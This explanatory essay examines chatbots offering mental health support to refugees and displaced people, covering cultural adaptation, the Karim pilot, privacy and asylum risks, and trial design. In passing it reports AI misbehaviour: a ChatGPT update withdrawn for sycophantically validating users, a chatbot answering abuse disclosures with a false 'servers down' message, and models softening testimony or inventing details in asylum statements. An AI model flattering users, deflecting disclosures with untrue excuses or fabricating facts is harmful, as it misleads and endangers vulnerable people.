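The interview may help clinicians recognise depression in people who speak another language, but the difference could be due to chance, and the interview did not reduce the number of patients left without a definite diagnosis. The only statistically significant result was for native Swedish speakers, who were not the main group the interview was intended for. The researchers made a dozen such comparisons, so one significant result by chance would not be surprising. They did not follow patients to see whether a changed diagnosis led to better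 care.

The interview may improve the relationship between patient and clinician more than it improves diagnosis. *Patients' and clinicians' experiences of the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview* cites research suggesting that it can improve rapport and build trust. Those benefits would matter for a chatbot, but all this evidence comes from interviews by trained clinicians who could act on what they heard.

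A chatbot also can't ask 16 questions of someone who writes at two in the morning. It could ask one or two, though even that would be unusual. In CultureCare, questions were the rarest kind of support in the human replies, and the models relied on naming feelings, reassurance, suggestions and information.

Developers could train models to ask users about their distress rather than infer it from their culture. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes simulated patients who each have their own idioms of distress and explanation of the trouble. The researchers chose each patient's cultural identity independently of the diagnosis. If every simulated refugee had PTSD, a model would learn to assume it without asking. They also required patients from the same culture to differ from one another. Reviewers did not necessarily share the cultures they were reviewing,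 so they may have missed some errors.

### Three replies to the woman with the tight chest

The woman in the settlement wrote that her chest was tight and that she was eating without knowing whether her mother and son were. An unadapted reply might be:

> I'm sorry you're feeling so anxious tonight. That's completely understandable. Try naming five things you can see around you. Remember that you can't care for others if you don't care for yourself. If this continues, consider speaking to a mental health professional.

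Now suppose that the developer has told the model that its users are Sudanese refugees, and that it should answer as one of them:

> My sister, as a fellow Sudanese I know what we carry. The trauma of the war is still in your chest. In our culture we don't take such things to doctors. Be patient, pray, and sit with the women of your community, who will carry this with you.

Nearly everything in this reply is a guess, although it sounds much closer to her and an AI judge scoring for cultural knowledge might well rate it higher. The model is not Sudanese. She wrote about food and two absent people, not about the war. She may not pray, and she may have no women to sit with, because people from her town may have ended up elsewhere. The sentence about doctors could also be dangerous for someone with a tight chest.

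A reply that asks might be:

> You're eating tonight and you don't know if your mother and your son are. Does your chest feel the same as on other nights, or is there pain or trouble breathing? If there is, please wake someone and go to the clinic now. If it's the same as before, when did you last hear from them? There may be a way to get news.

This reply contains no facts about Sudan and makes no claim about what she feels. It repeats her own words, checks for an emergency and then turns to what she seems to care about most. It still assumes, for instance, that there is a clinic and that she would welcome a practical question. If she wanted company, two questions in a row could feel like filling in a form. No one has compared replies like these three by testing them with displaced people.

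The chatbot would learn more from her next message than from her nationality. If she answers that God is testing her, it can talk about patience and prayer, because she brought up her faith. If she answers that she is a nurse and has checked her own pulse, it can skip the breathing exercise and help her look for a phone number.

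## What can go wrong when the user is displaced?

A chatbot that asks people about their lives is less likely to stereotype them, but it also collects details that could harm a displaced person if the wrong people read them. It can also put displaced people in danger in ways that have little to do with culture, such as by sending someone to a clinic that has closed. Critics of chatbots for refugees have focused on one small experiment in Lebanon, which used a much simpler program than those people use today.

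### Karim

In March 2016 the Silicon Valley company X2AI launched Karim, a chatbot for Syrian refugees in Lebanon. Users wrote in Arabic by text message or Facebook Messenger, and the program analysed their words to choose a response. X2AI developed the pilot with Field Innovation Team, a non-profit that brings technology to disaster recovery, and Singularity University, a business incubator.

X2AI's chatbot Karim was presented as psychological help for people who had almost no therapists. The company called it a "friend", which sets a lower standard than a treatment, but *The Guardian* reported in a headline that it "delivers psychological support to Syrian refugees". Karim was a pared-down version of Tess, X2AI's chatbot for Americans with anxiety or mild depression. Therapists worked alongside Tess, but X2AI provided none for Karim's users.

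Karim also had trouble with Arabic dialects. Standard Arabic and Google Translate had not worked well enough, so the developers hired Syrians to translate its messages into Damascus Arabic.

X2AI tried Karim on about 60 Syrians, "mostly men and boys", in a country with more than a million Syrian refugees. There seems to be no published evaluation, so it is unclear whether the participants felt better, worse or the same. The case is useful mainly for the questions it raised about how companies and aid agencies test such programs.

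### Madianou's criticism of humanitarian experiments

In *Nonhuman humanitarianism*, the media scholar Madianou (2021) used Karim as one of several examples in a broader argument against "AI for good". She interviewed 45 people in and around the aid sector, attended 12 industry events and hackathons, and tried some of the chatbots herself.

Madianou argues that trials among refugees serve both donors, who want aid agencies to cut costs and produce evidence of impact, and technology companies, which want attention for new products. Karim brought X2AI coverage in *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian*, and one of her interviewees called such projects "essentially advertising for companies". The refugees bear the risk of an untested product and have little power to object. She compares this to the use of colonies as laboratories and asks why Americans should get a therapist with their chatbot when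 traumatised Syrians do not.

She also found that the chatbots worked badly. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) ran one for two refugee settlements in Kenya, Kakuma and Kalobeyei. On 2 December 2020 it told her that the next food payment would arrive on 27 May. When she asked why the two settlements received different amounts, it replied that it did not understand. UNHCR withdrew a chatbot it had piloted in Jordan after finding legal, data protection and other problems.

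Madianou interviewed aid officials, donors, business people, developers, government representatives, consultants and volunteers. Their accounts are good evidence about why agencies and companies build chatbots, but they can't show what Karim's users thought of it. Good publicity for X2AI does not make Karim harmful, and a first pilot ought to be small. X2AI's more serious failing was that it apparently published no results.

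Her complaint that these programs can't hold a conversation no longer applies to generative chatbots. Her claim that organisations in rich countries design them all is also less true now. The American University of Beirut built HIBA, a multilingual AI chatbot that gives displaced people health information, though the university has not yet assessed whether HIBA changes people's health behaviour. The Kenya Red Cross runs its own AI mental health chatbot, ChatCare. Local teams still usually depend on language models that someone else trained, so they have more control over the instructions and testing than over how the model tends to behave.

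Her criticism of experiments has, if anything, become more pressing, because displaced people can now try an untested product without anyone launching a pilot. Al Jazeera's *ChatGPT therapy* describes Sarah Rammal, a 22-year-old Lebanese businesswoman who lost her home and shop when Israeli forces burned them. She rented a flat in Beirut and "started talking to ChatGPT every night just to release the pain". Because no agency recruited her, none has a duty to find out how she fared.

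Madianou's earlier research in the Philippines found that after Typhoon Haiyan in 2013, many survivors felt they owed aid agencies gratitude and avoided criticising in public what they criticised in private. High satisfaction ratings from refugees in a pilot may therefore partly reflect politeness.

### Who gets to interpret the experience?

The philosophers Pozzi and De Proost (2025) argue in *Keeping an AI on the mental health of vulnerable populations* that a chatbot like Karim can wrong people even if it gives them accurate information. They build on Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower, such as disbelieving a witness because of her accent.

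Their main concern is a variant that the philosopher Christopher Hookway described. He imagined a teacher who willingly answers a student's requests for information but ignores any question meant as a contribution to the discussion. The teacher trusts the student to receive knowledge but not to help produce it. Students treated this way may lose confidence and stop asking questions.

Pozzi and De Proost apply this to therapy, where patients not only exchange information but also form theories about their troubles, question them and change their minds. They argue that Karim left little room for this because it fitted refugees' messages into options its designers had chosen, and so treated refugees as objects of an inquiry into their own lives. They conclude that the shortage of therapists, an injustice in how societies distribute care, does not justify this second injustice.

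Their account of Karim is partly conjecture. They did not analyse its conversations or interview its users, and their evidence that chatbots only "push information out" comes from one of Madianou's interviewees, who was talking about a different program that answered refugees' practical questions. The conclusion also depends on whether a refugee has anyone else to talk to. If she has nobody, she can still work out what her suffering means after a clumsy exchange with a chatbot, unless the exchange discourages her.

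A generative chatbot lets users reply in their own words, which resolves much of the objection to fixed options. The woman with the tight chest could write that she is not anxious and that her chest hurts because her son may be hungry, and the chatbot would probably accept this and continue from there.

Accepting whatever a user says is a poor way to take her seriously. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after three days because the model had become too eager to please, and was validating doubts and fuelling anger. Generative models can also supply an interpretation that the user never offered, as when they blamed an immigrant's distress on immigration status. Pozzi and De Proost's worry still applies here, since a fluent explanation may be harder to resist than a menu that obviously doesn't fit.

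They propose that designers treat taking part in the interpretation as a basic human capability and ask what would prevent a particular group from exercising it. They accept that nobody has yet turned this into technical requirements. In a modest version, a chatbot would offer its interpretation as a guess and ask what the user thinks.

### Referrals that lead nowhere, or to the police

Consider another invented case. A woman in a camp borrows her brother-in-law's phone and writes to a generative chatbot:

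> The neighbour comes when the men are away at work. I do not want to be alone in the tent.

She may be describing sexual violence or the threat of it. In *Enabling access or automating empathy?*, a paper on AI chatbots for survivors of gender-based violence, Spencer and Masboungi (2025) point out that survivors often use indirect or coded language, which varies between communities and which chatbots sometimes miss. A chatbot that treats her message as a sign of loneliness might suggest that she invite a friend over.

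If the chatbot does recognise the danger, it will probably refer her to a service that may no longer exist. Spencer and Masboungi note that the United States cut close to 80 per cent of its aid agency's budget, disrupting support for survivors and for mental health. The cuts were severe enough that a group of UN bodies, charities and Red Cross organisations wrote a joint appeal on mental health and psychosocial support (MHPSS), the IASC MHPSS Reference Group's *MHPSS in Humanitarian Action* (2025). A language model that learned about a clinic before the cuts may still recommend it. Searching the web helps only if someone has updated the clinic's page. An aid worker told Madianou that sending refugees to the wrong meeting point could cost them hours of travel and money they can't spare.

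A displaced rape survivor may have good reason to fear a support service, even one that is open to her. In some countries, the law requires anyone who treats a rape survivor to report the crime to the police. She may not want a prosecution, and if she is undocumented, she may fear that the police will detain her. If she lives in a camp, other people there may also see her walk in. Advice to "contact a local support service" therefore leaves out what she most needs to know, which is what the staff will do with what she tells them.

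Some chatbots refuse to discuss violence. When Spencer and Masboungi asked one called Elomia direct questions about it, the app displayed a notice that it was "not sufficient" for abuse, trauma or crisis, and offered a hotline. This is a sensible precaution for the company, but someone disclosing abuse for the first time may take it as a rejection and not try again. Another chatbot repeatedly answered disclosures of violence with a message that its servers seemed to be down.

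### Shared phones, seized phones and company records

The woman's most immediate problem may be the phone. Spencer and Masboungi warn that families in many places share phones, and that male relatives or the abuser may monitor them. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could also expose her by mentioning last week's disclosure to whoever opens the app next. Deleting the conversation is not always safe either, because an empty history can arouse suspicion.

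Access to phones is unequal even before monitoring begins. When WFP piloted its chatbot in Kenya, about 90 per cent of households in Kakuma had a phone, but fewer than 20 per cent in neighbouring Kalobeyei did. Someone who depends on a neighbour's phone cannot talk to a chatbot privately.

Soldiers, militias and border guards can also search a phone. A small risk at each search adds up for someone who passes a checkpoint every day. If each search has a probability $q$ of turning up a dangerous conversation, the chance that at least one of $n$ searches will find it is

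$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q$ at 1 per cent, the chance reaches about 50 per cent after 70 searches, or ten weeks of daily checks. Deleting the conversation soon after writing it would remove nearly all of this risk from the phone, though the company might still have a copy.

That copy creates a separate risk. Karim's users wrote through Facebook Messenger, and Madianou points out that Karim's makers had no control over what Facebook did with the messages or the record of who sent them and when. Aid agencies' own systems are not always safer. For example, hackers broke into those of several UN agencies in 2019. A government may also be able to obtain a company's records by legal order, which matters a great deal to someone who has fled that government or one of its allies.

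Users may not expect any of this, because the chatbots' makers promise privacy. The Kenya Red Cross advertises ChatCare as confidential, but its terms warn people not to share personal or sensitive information, say it "cannot guarantee complete data security", and leave users to proceed at their own risk. It is hard to see how anyone could discuss their distress under those terms. Spencer and Masboungi cite research in which people who trusted mental health chatbots more also took fewer precautions, so a chatbot's warm, reassuring manner may increase the danger.

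### Conversations that could affect an asylum claim

Asylum officers often have little evidence besides the applicant's own account, and may treat changes in it as a sign of lying. But traumatised people's accounts do change. In 2002 the psychologist Jane Herlihy and her colleagues interviewed 39 Kosovan and Bosnian refugees twice and found frequent discrepancies between their two accounts. Among people with severe PTSD symptoms, the discrepancies increased with the time between interviews.

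A chatbot conversation is another dated account, which the applicant wrote without expecting an official to read it. A man who fled after an arrest might spend an evening writing about his debts and the lack of work at home. An official who saw only that conversation might decide that he had come for money, even if he had also fled persecution. Officials sometimes look at phones. Since 2017 German law has allowed them to read data from the phones of some asylum seekers who arrive without identity papers, and in 2022 the High Court in London ruled that the British government had acted unlawfully in seizing the phones of people who arrived by small boat. It is not known how often chatbot conversations have affected asylum claims.

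Asking the chatbot to help write an asylum claim may be the greater danger. A model asked to make a statement clearer can fill a gap in the applicant's memory with a plausible date or prison name, which the applicant then has to defend. It can also soften the account, as ChatGPT seems to have done when it summarised Palestinian testimonies.

Legal questions will come up in conversations about distress, because uncertainty about legal status is one of its main causes, and a wrong answer about a deadline could do more lasting damage than a badly chosen breathing exercise. The Refugee Solidarity Network (2024) tested a prototype chatbot on asylum questions in Turkey, checking whether its guidance was accurate, specific and relevant in several languages. The organisation considers information necessary for refugees to use their rights and saw possible benefits in such tools, but it warned aid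 groups to expect significant challenges.

An asylum seeker can still talk about what happened. He could leave out names and places when he writes to a chatbot, and have a lawyer or legal aid group check any statement before he submits it.

### Treating a wrong as a symptom

Summerfield accused trauma programmes of turning political and moral catastrophes into technical problems. A chatbot can do the same with individual complaints. Madianou asked the WFP chatbot why one settlement received more than the other, which was a question about fairness. That older program replied that it did not understand, so its failure was obvious. A generative chatbot built for emotional support might reply that the situation sounds frustrating and that her feelings are valid. This is more pleasant to read, but it leaves her without an explanation or a way to complain.

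Madianou found that after Typhoon Haiyan, agencies collected comments about their own projects but did not record or answer people's wider concerns. If refugees took their grievances to a private chatbot that soothed them, agencies might hear even less, which could affect other refugees too. But a generative chatbot could also explain the payment rules, help someone draft a complaint and tell her where to send it, provided its developers gave it accurate information and let it criticise the agency that paid for it.

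Distress and injustice also occur together, so a chatbot should be able to address both. A man whose employer has kept his passport may need a lawyer as well as help sleeping. A useful reply would treat his anger as a reasonable response to what the employer did, and discuss how to get the passport back before suggesting a breathing exercise.

### Last-resort access or harm?

The best argument for offering chatbots to survivors of violence is that many of them have no one else they can safely tell. Shame, distance, fighting and reporting laws keep women from services. Spencer and Masboungi quote an academic who says that for most people the choice is "chatbot versus nothing". They also cite evidence that people may reveal sensitive matters more readily to a chatbot than to a person. In Britain, a chatbot made by the company Limbic reportedly raised referrals to specialist mental health care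 by 15 per cent, and by 31 per cent among ethnic minorities.

The British result depends on having specialists to refer people to. Spencer and Masboungi reviewed the literature, interviewed experts and examined five publicly available AI chatbots designed to support mental health. They found no public research on mental health chatbots in conflicts and emergencies, and no evidence that such chatbots help with trauma or crisis counselling. None of the five chatbots' providers accepted liability for what its chatbot wrote, and all ruled out use in a crisis.

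Such disclaimers don't determine how people use a chatbot. Chayn, a charity run by survivors of abuse, built a chatbot to point women to information and local support. The charity involved survivors at every stage and added several safeguards, but women still used the chatbot as a crisis service, according to the conversation logs. Chayn retired it in 2020.

Spencer and Masboungi conclude that the risks currently outweigh the benefits in humanitarian crises, and recommend using chatbots only where human services exist. But this rule excludes places without human services, where the argument for chatbots as a last resort is strongest. They could reply that disclosing a rape is especially dangerous when nobody can act on it, which is plausible but untested. They acknowledge that a lack of evidence is not in itself a reason to reject a tool.

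The researchers did not interview survivors, because they lacked the resources to do so safely. They also excluded chatbots not designed for mental health, so they did not compare purpose-built chatbots with the general-purpose ones that women may already be using on their phones.

### What aid organisations advise

In March 2026, WHO published recommendations on AI in mental health from an online workshop that the Delft Digital Ethics Centre, a WHO collaborator, had organised in January. Mondai's *Towards Responsible AI for Mental Health & Well-being* explains that the workshop was meant to produce initial guidelines and set directions for research. According to HTN's *WHO issues three recommendations for responsible AI use in mental health* (2026), the experts discussed the growing use, particularly by young people, of generative tools "neither designed nor tested for mental health". Rammal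 was using a tool of this kind in Beirut.

The Red Cross and Red Crescent movement has more direct experience. IFRC's *Chatbots in Humanitarian Contexts* (2023) collects lessons from practitioners, mostly about older programs because it appeared only months after ChatGPT. In Elrha's *Evidence from the frontline*, a podcast made with the movement's mental health hub, the hosts ask whether AI chatbots are going "too far, too fast" and cite Karim as a warning. They think chatbots show some promise for young people and for milder problems, as part of a wider programme. Before agencies go further, they want shared evidence, common standards, protocols for crises and an assessment of costs. They also suggest using AI to train and supervise staff, to keep it away from vulnerable users.

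In an essay from the first years of messaging-app chatbots, UNHCR judged that commercial AI had a long way to go before it could replace all the human parts of a conversation. Chatbots have since become far more fluent, but fluency does not solve the legal and data protection problems that were part of UNHCR's trouble in Jordan.

Following the advice costs money. One British firm told Spencer and Masboungi that testing a chatbot's safety and performance would cost about $170,000 for the first six weeks. The International Rescue Committee, an aid agency, estimates that its mental health chatbot Yalla Nihki costs about $10 per user, including outreach, monitoring and a specialist who supervises high-risk cases. A $170,000 test would double the cost per user for a programme with 17,000 users, and a small charity could not afford it. Agencies could share the expense by testing one system together,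 but they would still have to check it in each language and place.

### The case for imperfect support

Waiting for good evidence also harms people. Most displaced people will never see a psychologist, and some will spend years without help while researchers plan trials. The scripted programs in Lebanon and Jordan reduced depression with only a few minutes of human contact a week, so support doesn't have to come from an expert to be useful. Without a carefully built chatbot, people will still use general-purpose ones, and it seems patronising to tell a displaced adult that she can't judge whether talking to ChatGPT makes her feel better.

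This case is weaker when it assumes that the alternative is nothing. Displaced people may have relatives, neighbours or a congregation, and some can reach a therapist by video. Arab News' *How a Syrian refugee built a global mental health lifeline* describes Peace Therapist, a platform that a Syrian refugee founded to connect people with remote support, free for refugees. The founder pays for it without government or organisational sponsors, so a donor's choice between a chatbot and a platform like this one could determine which survives.

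The balance probably depends on what the chatbot is for. Help with sleep, everyday stress or finding information carries modest risks, and an agency could reasonably offer it where there are no specialists, if it stores little and makes no promise of secrecy that it can't keep. Counselling survivors of violence or people thinking of suicide needs a person who can act, and an agency without one should not advertise a chatbot for that purpose. Some users will disclose such things anyway, as Chayn's did, so every chatbot needs a decent response. For the woman in the tent, it might be:

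> Can anyone else read this phone? You can leave out anything that isn't safe to write. If you are in danger now, is there someone nearby you trust who could stay with you? I don't know which services near you are open, or whether they have to report to the police. You can ask them about the police before you give your name.

An agency that kept a current list of services could replace the last two sentences with an address and an answer.

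## How could the cultural validity of a chatbot's support be tested?

Suppose an aid agency plans to offer a generative chatbot in Congolese Swahili to Congolese refugees in a settlement in western Uganda. One version gives the model's usual replies in Swahili, and the other follows instructions that people from the settlement helped to write. The agency wants to know whether users understand each version as intended, whether its ideas make sense to them, and whether it helps. Researchers have used most of the steps below, mainly with questionnaires and self-help programmes, but no published evaluation of a chatbot appears to have used all of them.

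### Asking how people describe suffering and recovery

Before anyone sees the chatbot, the agency should collect local accounts of distress. Free listing is a quick way to do this. Interviewers ask people to name everything they can think of on a topic, then count how often each answer comes up. For *Exploring the mental health and psychosocial problems of Congolese refugees*, Chiumento, Rutayisire and colleagues (2020) used free listing in Kyangwali, a settlement in western Uganda, and in a camp in Rwanda. Their methods were related to those Bolton used in Rwandan villages. In each place, 30 adults listed the problems that adults there face, and a second interviewer wrote down their answers.

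In Uganda, 16 people named food shortages, 15 a lack of medicine and 12 a lack of water. Eight named discrimination (*ubaguzi*), and four said torture and trauma victims got no help. The researchers then selected problems involving thoughts, feelings or relationships. They asked 11 people whom others considered knowledgeable, none of them health or social workers, about the causes and effects of these problems and what people already did about them.

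Lists like this depend on the question and on who asks it. People who associate the interviewer with an aid agency will probably mention things an agency can supply. Only three of the 30 people in Uganda mentioned violence at home, which is hard to raise with a stranger.

For a chatbot, the agency would also need to ask about recovery, for example "How can you tell that someone who was suffering is getting better?" and "What would a good neighbour say to them?" If people answer that a recovering woman greets others again and goes back to her field, the agency has two outcomes that a depression questionnaire would not have included. The agency would also learn local words to listen for. *An evaluation of a common elements treatment approach for youth* reports that researchers in Somali refugee camps learned the term *didsan*, or "shock", which their Somali colleagues explained as a person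 who "fears everything because they remember bad experiences".

### Checking translations by asking what they mean

Next, the agency has to translate its questionnaires and any fixed messages. In back-translation, one translator puts the text into Swahili and another, who has not seen the original, puts it back into English. Comparing the two English texts exposes omissions and reversed meanings, but it can miss an overly literal translation. If the first translator renders "I feel blue" with the Swahili word for the colour, the second will write "I feel blue", and the two English texts will match.

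Cognitive interviews catch such errors by asking people what they took each item to mean. For *Development and cross-cultural testing of the International Depression Symptom Scale (IDSS)*, researchers asked 60 participants to describe each question in their own words, say whether any part made no sense, recall what they were thinking when they chose an answer, and say whether answering was easy. Even a few interviews can help. *The refugee post-migration stress scale (RPMS)* describes how the developers of an Arabic questionnaire for Syrians in Sweden interviewed seven people, who thought aloud as they answered. Pre-testing can also show that the original question is badly written. One item on the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, asks whether people have been moving slowly or been restless. People in a Dutch pre-test found this very hard to answer, so the researchers split it in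 two (*Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe*).

A generative chatbot writes its replies during the conversation, so the agency can only check a sample. It could write 200 messages based on the local accounts, collect the replies, and ask Congolese Swahili speakers to explain what each reply advises. Even if they misunderstood none of the 200, the true rate of misunderstanding could be as high as about 1.5 per cent (the rough upper limit is three divided by the number checked). At 10,000 replies a month, that would be 150 misunderstood replies.

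Human speakers should do the testing, because a language model can interpret the same message differently in different languages. In one example from *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (2026), human readers rated a crisis message as highly urgent in every language, while a language model's ratings ranged from "not urgent" to "critical".

### Measurement invariance

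People can understand every question on a questionnaire and still answer in ways that make their scores misleading. A questionnaire has measurement invariance when its scores relate to the underlying condition in the same way in every group.

Suppose true distress runs from 0 to 10, and the agency uses one questionnaire for the refugees and their Ugandan neighbours. The neighbours' average score at distress level $D$ is $4 + 2D$. The refugees' average is $2D$, because they are reluctant to agree that they have felt "worthless", however bad they feel. If both groups average 12, the agency would conclude that they need equal help, although the neighbours' distress is 4 and the refugees' is 6. A clinic that admitted everyone scoring at least 12 would accept a neighbour at distress level 4 and turn away a refugee at level 5.

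Researchers check for this in stages, asking whether the same questions group together in each population (configural invariance), whether scores rise equally fast with distress (metric invariance), and whether people with equal distress get equal scores (scalar invariance). In the example, only scalar invariance fails. The agency could still compare the groups' improvement, because a one-point fall in distress lowers the score by two points in both groups. If the refugees' scores rose only half as fast, the same improvement would look half as large.

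Researchers test invariance by fitting a statistical model that lets the groups differ, then forcing the groups to be equal and measuring how much worse the model fits. *A cross-sectional study examining the reliability and invariance* did this for a questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress in ten countries and regions. The first two kinds of invariance held. Forcing the groups to have equal starting points lowered an index of fit by at least 0.09, while researchers usually accept a fall of no more than 0.01. Average scores are therefore not a safe basis for ranking the ten places by distress.

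A question may not match how people express suffering. *Assessing Somatic Symptoms With the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-15) in Syrian Refugees* notes that refugees may hesitate to agree with statements that don't fit their own idioms. But differences on single questions do not always matter. *Cross-cultural validation of the German and Turkish versions of the PHQ-9* found that Germans and Turkish immigrants in Germany answered some questions differently, including those on sleep and appetite, but their total scores were still comparable.

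The agency is unlikely to find a published answer for its own users. For example, Wind, van der Aa and colleagues (2017), in *The assessment of psychopathology among traumatized refugees*, examined two standard questionnaires by grouping 1,256 patients by language family. The 134 patients in the Niger-Congo group spoke languages from a family that includes Swahili and more than a thousand others.

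A trial within one settlement avoids comparisons between nations, but the agency still has to compare scores before and after, and between the two versions. A chatbot that spends six weeks naming feelings may teach users to recognise themselves in the word "worthless", which would raise their scores even if their distress had not increased.

### Letting users name their own problems

The Psychological Outcome Profiles scale (PSYCHLOPS) avoids some of these difficulties by letting people choose what it measures. Each person names the problem that troubles them most, another problem, and one thing that is hard to do because of these problems. They rate each of these and their general wellbeing from 0 to 5, and later rate the same problems again. The total runs from 0 to 20, and higher scores are worse.

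A woman in the settlement might name two problems, having no news of her son (5) and having no land to plant (4). She finds it hard to sleep through the night (4) and rates her wellbeing at 3, for a total of 16. Six weeks later she gives 5, 4, 2 and 2, a total of 13. She sleeps better, but neither problem has changed. The agency should read the answers as well as the total, since news of her son might have helped her more than any conversation.

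Burchert and colleagues gave the Step-by-Step app to Syrians in Egypt, of whom 38 per cent named a practical problem as their worst and 15 per cent a psychological one. The app's effect on these self-chosen problems was 0.15 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. In the Lebanese trial, which included weekly contact with a helper, the effect was 0.40. *'A labyrinth with no way out'* (Demetry, Kanabi and colleagues, 2026) sorted the answers of 115 young Arabic-speaking refugees into difficulties within themselves, with exile and with other people. All had signed up for online CBT, so they were probably more inclined than most refugees to describe a problem as psychological.

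PSYCHLOPS has weaknesses as a main outcome measure. A chatbot can't supply land, so it will seem ineffective for people who name land as a problem, and two people's totals measure different things. Its four ratings were fairly consistent with one another in Egypt (0.83, where 1 is perfect) but less so among women in Nairobi who had experienced gender-based violence (0.64), according to *Effectiveness of a brief behavioural intervention on psychological distress among women*. Some inconsistency is natural because a woman's two worst problems need not improve together. The agency would do best to use PSYCHLOPS with the local signs of recovery and one short symptom scale that allows comparison with other trials.

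Adding many more questionnaires would drive people away. Burchert's team dropped its questions about traumatic events after pilot participants found the opening assessment too long and too focused on trauma.

### Rating whole conversations

Before a trial, the agency should have people read complete conversations, because some faults don't show in any single reply. In a test in *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026), a simulated older man mentioned that his father used to beat him, then changed the subject to the cost of his medicines. GPT-5.5 went along with the change. Several replies later, DeepSeek V4 Pro returned unasked to "the boy whose father beat him" and suggested that old wounds might be reopening. That reply sounds caring on its own, and only a reader who knows the man had changed the subject can see the fault.

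The agency needs two panels, because community members and clinicians are good at noticing different things. Community members can judge whether a reply would shame someone, or whether anyone would speak like that to an older woman. Clinicians can judge whether the chatbot missed a heart problem or a suicide risk. Neither panel should see the other's ratings or know which version of the chatbot produced the conversation. Asking either panel whether they like a reply is not enough, since lay raters in Chi and colleagues' experiment often missed replies that endorsed one side of a quarrel.

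The simplest measure of agreement can flatter the raters. Suppose that each panel approves 80 of 100 conversations and that they give the same verdict on 70. Panels that approved 80 per cent at random would agree on 68 per cent, since $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.06$$

The two panels agree barely more than they would by chance. The agency should report agreement within each panel as well as between them. If community members agree with one another and clinicians agree with one another, but the two panels disagree, then each panel is consistently applying its own standard, and averaging their scores would hide that difference.

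Experts often disagree too. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of chatbots' conversations with adolescents, three clinicians rated each of 30 conversations on separate criteria. At least two of the three agreed on 612 of 658 ratings, but the chance-corrected agreement among all three was only 0.55. Two psychologists who compared pairs of emotional-support conversations for Chacón Sartori preferred the same one 47 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance, though they had only 17 comparisons in common.

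AI judges are cheaper than human experts but are weakest at the cultural judgment this test most needs. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) had five leading models grade answers about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic that human experts had also graded. All five failed mainly on implicit cultural reasoning, where a grader has to judge as a native speaker would and can't rely on checking a word.

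### Comparing the two versions in a trial

Only a randomised trial can show whether the adapted chatbot helps more than the unadapted one. The closest precedent, *Effect of Cultural Adaptation of a Smartphone-Based Self-Help Programme* (Heim, Burchert and colleagues, 2024), compared two Albanian-language versions of Step-by-Step, a scripted programme, among Albanian-speaking immigrants in Switzerland and Germany. The more deeply adapted version added local idioms of distress, a new explanation of how the programme works, and an exercise on how using it could benefit the person's family or community.

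The researchers wanted 320 people to complete the opening questionnaires. They recruited through social media, doctors, a mosque, Albanian associations and a television programme, and enrolled 222 people, but 125 left during those questionnaires. Five people finished three sessions of one version and six finished three of the other. Only 18 answered the final questionnaires, so the trial provides almost no evidence on whether deep adaptation works. In *Why Did Our Trial Not Work Out?*, the team considered whether the recruitment had failed to reach people, whether people had not understood what was on offer, or whether it had not met their needs. They largely rejected the first explanation because posts had reached up to 23,000 people.

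The agency's trial would need to be much bigger. A cautious guess for the difference between two versions of a chatbot is 0.2 standard deviations. By the sample-size formula in the discussion of adapted therapy, the trial would need about 393 people per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

The final questionnaire must be answered by 393 people. The table shows 393 divided by the retention rates from trials of Step-by-Step.

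| Share lost | Where the rate comes from | People to enrol per version |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | Did not answer at three months, Egypt | about 610 |
| 69% | Did not answer at three months, Germany | about 1,270 |
| 86% | Did not finish the fourth session, Germany | about 2,800 |
| 92% | Did not answer after six weeks, Albanian speakers | about 4,900 |

At 86 per cent, the two versions together would need about 5,600 people. Kyangwali had about 109,000 residents, including children, so the agency would have to enrol about one in twenty of them.

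Enrolling more people makes up for the number who drop out, but it doesn't recover the information lost when they leave. If the adapted version keeps discouraged people who would have abandoned the other version, its remaining users will be sadder on average, and keeping them may make it look like the worse version.

The calculation also changes if people stop using the chatbot but still answer the questionnaires. Suppose that 14 per cent keep using it, and that the adapted version helps them by an extra 0.2 but gives the rest no extra benefit. The average difference is then $0.14 \times 0.2 = 0.028$, and detecting it would take about 20,000 people per version. Keeping people in the programme, perhaps with a weekly call from a helper, is therefore far more useful than recruiting more people.

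### Cheaper designs

The agency can reduce these sample sizes by adjusting for each person's starting score. If starting and final scores have a correlation of $r$, the adjustment multiplies the required sample by $1 - r^2$. With a correlation of 0.6, a required sample of 393 falls to about 250.

A trial could also give each person both versions in random order. If people's two scores correlate at 0.5, about 200 people in total would give the same statistical power as 786 people who each use one version. This design suits immediate outcomes, such as whether someone understood a reply or felt respected, but not depression, because a breathing exercise learned from one version will still help during the other.

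Small pilots can reveal faults before either kind of trial. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes testing a chatbot on three successive groups for two weeks each. The researchers had no comparison group and called any change in symptoms exploratory. Such a pilot could show the agency early that people leave during the first questionnaire, as 80 people did in Heim's trial.

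### When the model changes during the trial

A trial takes a year or more, and companies replace their models faster than that. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* reports choosing GPT-4o in May 2025 because it was OpenAI's most widely used model. The study received ethical approval and tested the model that September, a month after OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT.

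The agency could fix one version for the whole trial, but not every company allows this. Chacón Sartori notes that in June 2026 Anthropic and DeepSeek returned only a model's general name, without a dated version. The agency could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, but it would finish the trial with an old model and have to install any safety improvements itself.

The same model can perform differently each time it is tested. When Chacón Sartori ran the same tests five times, Claude Opus 4.7, the steadiest of three models, scored anywhere from 2 to 10 out of 10 for giving crisis resources. Instructions also affect a model's responses. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), which tested cultural appropriateness in Arabic using 29,214 judgments by native speakers, found that a single instruction could give a model a culturally appropriate stance and that a generic instruction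 could remove it. The agency should therefore test the chatbot with the exact instructions it will use and record the model and instructions for every conversation.

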